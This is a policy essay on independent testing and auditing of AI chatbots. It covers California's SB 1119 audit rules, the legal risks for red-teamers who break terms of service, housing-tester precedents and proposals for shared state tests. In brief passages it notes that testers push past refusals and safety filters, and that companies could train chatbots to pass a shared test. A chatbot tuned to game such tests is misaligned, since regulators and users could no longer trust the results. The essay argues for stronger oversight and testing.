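California's new audits of chatbots will look more like Gujarat's ordinary system than the reformed one. In September 2026 the state enacted SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks and take reasonable measures against harms such as encouraging self-harm. The audits start later. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, sets these rules:

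| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who audits? | An independent auditor from outside the company; the company arranges the audit |
| When? | By 1 January 2029, or before the company first releases a companion chatbot if that is later; then every two years, and before any major update that the company's own assessment finds riskier for children |
| Who is exempt? | Companies that don't let children use their chatbots; until 2032, also companies with revenue under $500 million in the previous year |
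| Who sees the full report? | The company; the state attorney general can obtain it only "for cause", and the company may redact trade secrets and private information |
| What does everyone else see? | A high-level summary on the company's website |

A second law covers the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must register with the state from 2029 and can't audit their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. But reasonable pay from the audited company doesn't count as a conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors also needed certification and could lose it for filing false reports, but many filed them anyway. Neither California law provides for random assignment, central payment or routine repeat tests.

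The auditor could also approve the company's safety measures without testing the chatbot, because SB 1119 defines the audit as a check of the company's internal controls, processes and systems. The report does have to document how the company itself tested those measures.

The attorney general will automatically receive a summary that the company writes. An officer of the company must confirm that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The summary has to cover any material departures from the law, so an honest one could give the attorney general cause to demand the full report, but the company could hide that cause by writing a misleading one.

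An earlier, much stricter version of the bill required annual audits, sent every full report to the attorney general and gave approved researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Trade associations called the bill's duties too burdensome, and a start-up group argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. That concern is reasonable, but the $500 million threshold is very high and would almost certainly have exempted Character.AI, which Kentucky sued over harm to children.

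California could add the most useful part of the Gujarat reform for about $60,000, at the prices estimated earlier. The attorney general's staff could open ordinary accounts, run scripted conversations with ten audited chatbots, and compare the results with the audits. Each audit would need to report a measured failure rate, which SB 1119 doesn't require.

### Outsiders who publish

Groups that test products and publish the results don't depend on fees from the companies they test. The best evidence that publicity can get a regulator to act comes from China, where officials and the public can both see readings from monitors at about 24,600 major polluters. More than a third of these firms broke the limits in 2019, even though regulators could see the violations.

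In an eight-month experiment, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*) had volunteers check the readings every day. A lottery decided in advance whether the volunteers would respond to a firm's violations by complaining publicly on Weibo (a social media site), complaining privately to the regulator or the firm, or doing nothing. Violations fell by more than 60% among firms that faced public complaints and by about 25% among those that faced private ones, compared with firms that the volunteers left alone. The public and private complaints used essentially the same wording, so publicity seems to have made the difference.

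The researchers also added ten likes and ten shares to some Weibo posts, which normally received less than one of each. This made regulators 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Regulators didn't seem to neglect other polluters as a result. Where the experiment covered 95% of firms, the firms left out were no more likely to break the limits than those left out where it covered 70%.

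This result may not fully apply to US regulators. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted Chinese officials' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. The FTC has less reason to worry about unrest over a faulty text detector, though elected state attorneys general care about publicity. Chinese regulators could also punish violations once they decided to, while the FTC often can't fine a first offender.

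The volunteers could point to official readings, whereas AI testers usually have to produce their own evidence. A shocking conversation with a toy may attract far more attention than a careful study of a biased CV screener, even if the screener harms more people. Anyone can easily buy ten likes, including a company that wants a rival investigated. Publicity is a good way to get an agency to look at a result, but the agency still has to check it.

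### The legal risks of testing without permission

Outsiders often have to break a product's terms of service to test it. The terms commonly ban false identities, automated queries and attempts to get around safety filters, but a tester may need to pose as a child, send hundreds of messages and push back after a refusal.

The company's easiest response is to close the tester's account. Facebook did this in August 2021 to New York University researchers studying its political ads. A company can also sue, as X did in 2023 over research into hate speech on its platform by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Even if a small group wins such a case, it may not be able to afford the legal costs.

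Criminal prosecution is less likely. The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorisation. Researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles challenged it in *Sandvig v. Barr*. In 2020 the judge decided that breaking a website's terms of service wouldn't by itself violate the law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. But its policy defines security research as looking for security flaws, which may not cover testing for bias or dangerous advice.

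In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Under a voluntary promise, the company can decide that an embarrassing test wasn't in good faith, so the researchers suggested that independent organisations help decide who gets protection.

Legislators could go further and bar companies from enforcing contract terms that ban good-faith testing. Congress did something similar in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard contract terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews. Testers would still need to protect other users' data and avoid disrupting the service.

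### Housing testers and their right to sue

US housing law has relied on outside testers for decades. In a typical paired test, a Black person and a white person with similar incomes ask the same landlord about the same flat, then separately record what the landlord tells them.

Testers can sometimes sue over what they find. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company had told a Black tester that no flats were available and told a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even if she had never wanted a flat, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about what is available. The white tester had received truthful information, so he couldn't sue on that basis.

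The federal government pays for much of this work. Congress started with a $3 million pilot in 1987, and the budget for fiscal 2025 was $56 million. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) estimates that the groups this programme supports handle about three-quarters of the country's housing discrimination complaints. It quotes a 2011 study by the housing department, HUD, which found that cases were much more likely to end in an agreement or a finding against the landlord when these groups helped. That comparison somewhat overstates the groups' effect, because they drop weak complaints first. But the study also found that almost all testing evidence came from cases that involved these groups, so government investigators rarely produced their own.

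Public funding leaves the testers dependent on a government that may not want their evidence. HUD tried to cancel 78 of the grants in February 2025. In July 2026 it announced a plan to spend none of the 2025 budget on the grants that pay for investigations and testing, and $25 million on a single award for a law school. A federal judge set the plan aside that August, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). The alliance, which had brought the case, was still challenging HUD's plans for the 2026 money. A similar programme for AI testers would be safer if several states or foundations shared the cost.

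Organisations also find it harder to sue than they used to. *Havens* had let a fair-housing group sue because discrimination had disrupted its work and drained its resources, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that an organisation can't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something. In February 2026 the Second Circuit applied this stricter approach in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, where a group had sued the seller of a tenant-screening tool. Individual testers' right to sue seems safer, since the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee has refused to apply the new limits on organisations to an individual who sued under the Fair Housing Act.

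The Second Circuit case also shows that the right to sue isn't enough when two firms are involved. MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026) reports that the judges didn't think the Fair Housing Act excluded software sellers, but agreed that CoreLogic hadn't caused the refusal of housing. A tester who found a disparity in the tool would still have to show how it affected a landlord's decision.

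Testers of hiring software are in an even weaker position. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether people who pose as job applicants can sue under Title VII. The D.C. Circuit turned testers away in 1994, but the Seventh Circuit allowed them to sue in 2000. If a tester only submits invented CVs to a language model, no real applicant is rejected, so no one can sue as a rejected applicant. The result could still help a real applicant, or help an agency decide which firm to investigate.

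### Lawsuits based on website scans

Website accessibility lawsuits combine a very cheap test with a right to sue. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans discrimination by businesses that serve the public, and many courts apply it to their websites. A free scanner can check a page in seconds for problems such as images without the text descriptions that blind people's screen-reading software relies on. A lawyer can scan hundreds of sites and, if a client can show a real injury, sue the owners of those that fail.

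The law firm Seyfarth counted 2,258 federal suits of this kind in 2018 and 2,452 in 2024, and about 18,000 in total over those seven years. WebAIM, a non-profit group, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. It found detectable accessibility failures on 97.8% of those pages in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025.

The figures exaggerate how little the 18,000 lawsuits achieved. WebAIM's list includes foreign sites that US law may not reach. A page fails if it has even one error, so some companies that fixed serious barriers would still count as failing. The average number of errors per page fell from about 60 to 51 over the same period, even as pages became more complicated. However, scanners miss many barriers, such as a text description that is present but wrong.

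The low chance of a lawsuit probably explains much of the poor compliance. If 2,452 suits a year were spread evenly across a million failing sites, each site would have about a 0.25% chance of being sued that year. With a $20,000 settlement, the expected cost would be about $50, far less than the cost of repairing most sites. In the UK cookie programme, by contrast, the regulator contacted every failing site, and nearly all of them fixed the problem.

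Small businesses complain that these suits are mainly a way for lawyers to collect fees. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, has found that most defendants have revenue under $25 million. Federal law lets private plaintiffs in these cases recover their lawyers' fees but not damages. California law adds damages of at least $4,000 per violation. Lawyers can therefore make money by filing many similar cases and settling them quickly, and a shop that pays a settlement may have less left to fix its website.

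The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the violations are trivial. A blind customer who can't complete an online order is excluded whether the shop is large or small, and the government brings few of these cases itself. Giving businesses 60 days to repair their sites before they can be sued would protect those that act promptly. It would also encourage others to wait for a letter before doing anything, unless the grace period applied only once.

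Fear of lawsuits can also create a market for fixes that don't work. The FTC's case against accessiBe concerned the claim that its AI tool could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. If companies faced thousands of suits over chatbot tests, some vendor would probably sell them an equally doubtful "safety certificate".

Under SB 1119, only a child who has suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue privately, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. This protects small companies from mass lawsuits by lawyers who use automated tests to find violations. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. When a test finds a danger before any child is hurt, only a public prosecutor can take the company to court under this law.

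### A shared test and a duty to respond

State attorneys general could share one set of tests instead of each designing their own. In December 2025, 42 of them signed a letter about chatbot safety. Testing 100 chatbots together would cost those 42 offices about $430,000 at the earlier prices, or roughly $10,000 per office. If each office ran its own tests, the total would be about $18 million. Each state could apply its own law to the shared results, and companies would find it harder to dismiss a method that dozens of states had adopted.

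With a shared test, companies would also have only one test to train their chatbots to pass, so precautions against cheating would matter even more. Any mistake in the test would affect every state's cases, which is a good reason to let outside researchers and companies examine old questions.

Public agencies have powers that outsiders lack, such as demanding records and seeking penalties. The main objection to relying on them is that they may not act. New York's regulator, for example, declined to fully investigate potential violations that state auditors had found. Requiring agencies to respond to test findings would at least make inaction visible.

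Such duties already exist for other products. Anyone can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a possible vehicle defect. The agency is supposed to grant or deny the petition within 120 days, and it must publish its reasons for any denial. In January 2021 it rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas, after concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The agency took more than a year and missed its deadline, but the petitioner got an answer that others could check. In the UK, approved consumer groups can file a "super-complaint" about a market, and the Competition and Markets Authority must say within 90 days what it will do.

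SB 1119 requires companies to let third parties report child-safety incidents starting in July 2027, and requires the attorney general to set up a system for consumer complaints by January 2028. But it sets no deadline for responding to either the reports or the complaints.

For AI products, an agency should have to respond only to test results that it can check without redoing the work from scratch. The tester would have to hand over full records and show that a second tester had obtained a similar result. The agency would then have 90 days to open an investigation, pass the result to another enforcer or publish its reasons for doing neither. To keep an investigation confidential, it could tell only the tester that it had accepted the result.

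If each response took 20 hours, 500 valid results a year would take 10,000 hours, or the work of about six people. That is a lot for a small state agency, and it could pull staff away from more serious cases that no outsider had tested. An agency could limit the burden by answering similar results together, or by accepting results only from approved groups, as the UK does with super-complaints.

A duty to respond wouldn't force an agency to sue. US courts generally leave that decision to the agency, with good reason, since it may have stronger cases to bring. But if the agency had to explain publicly why it wasn't acting against a chatbot, it would find it harder to claim it had seen no evidence of a problem.
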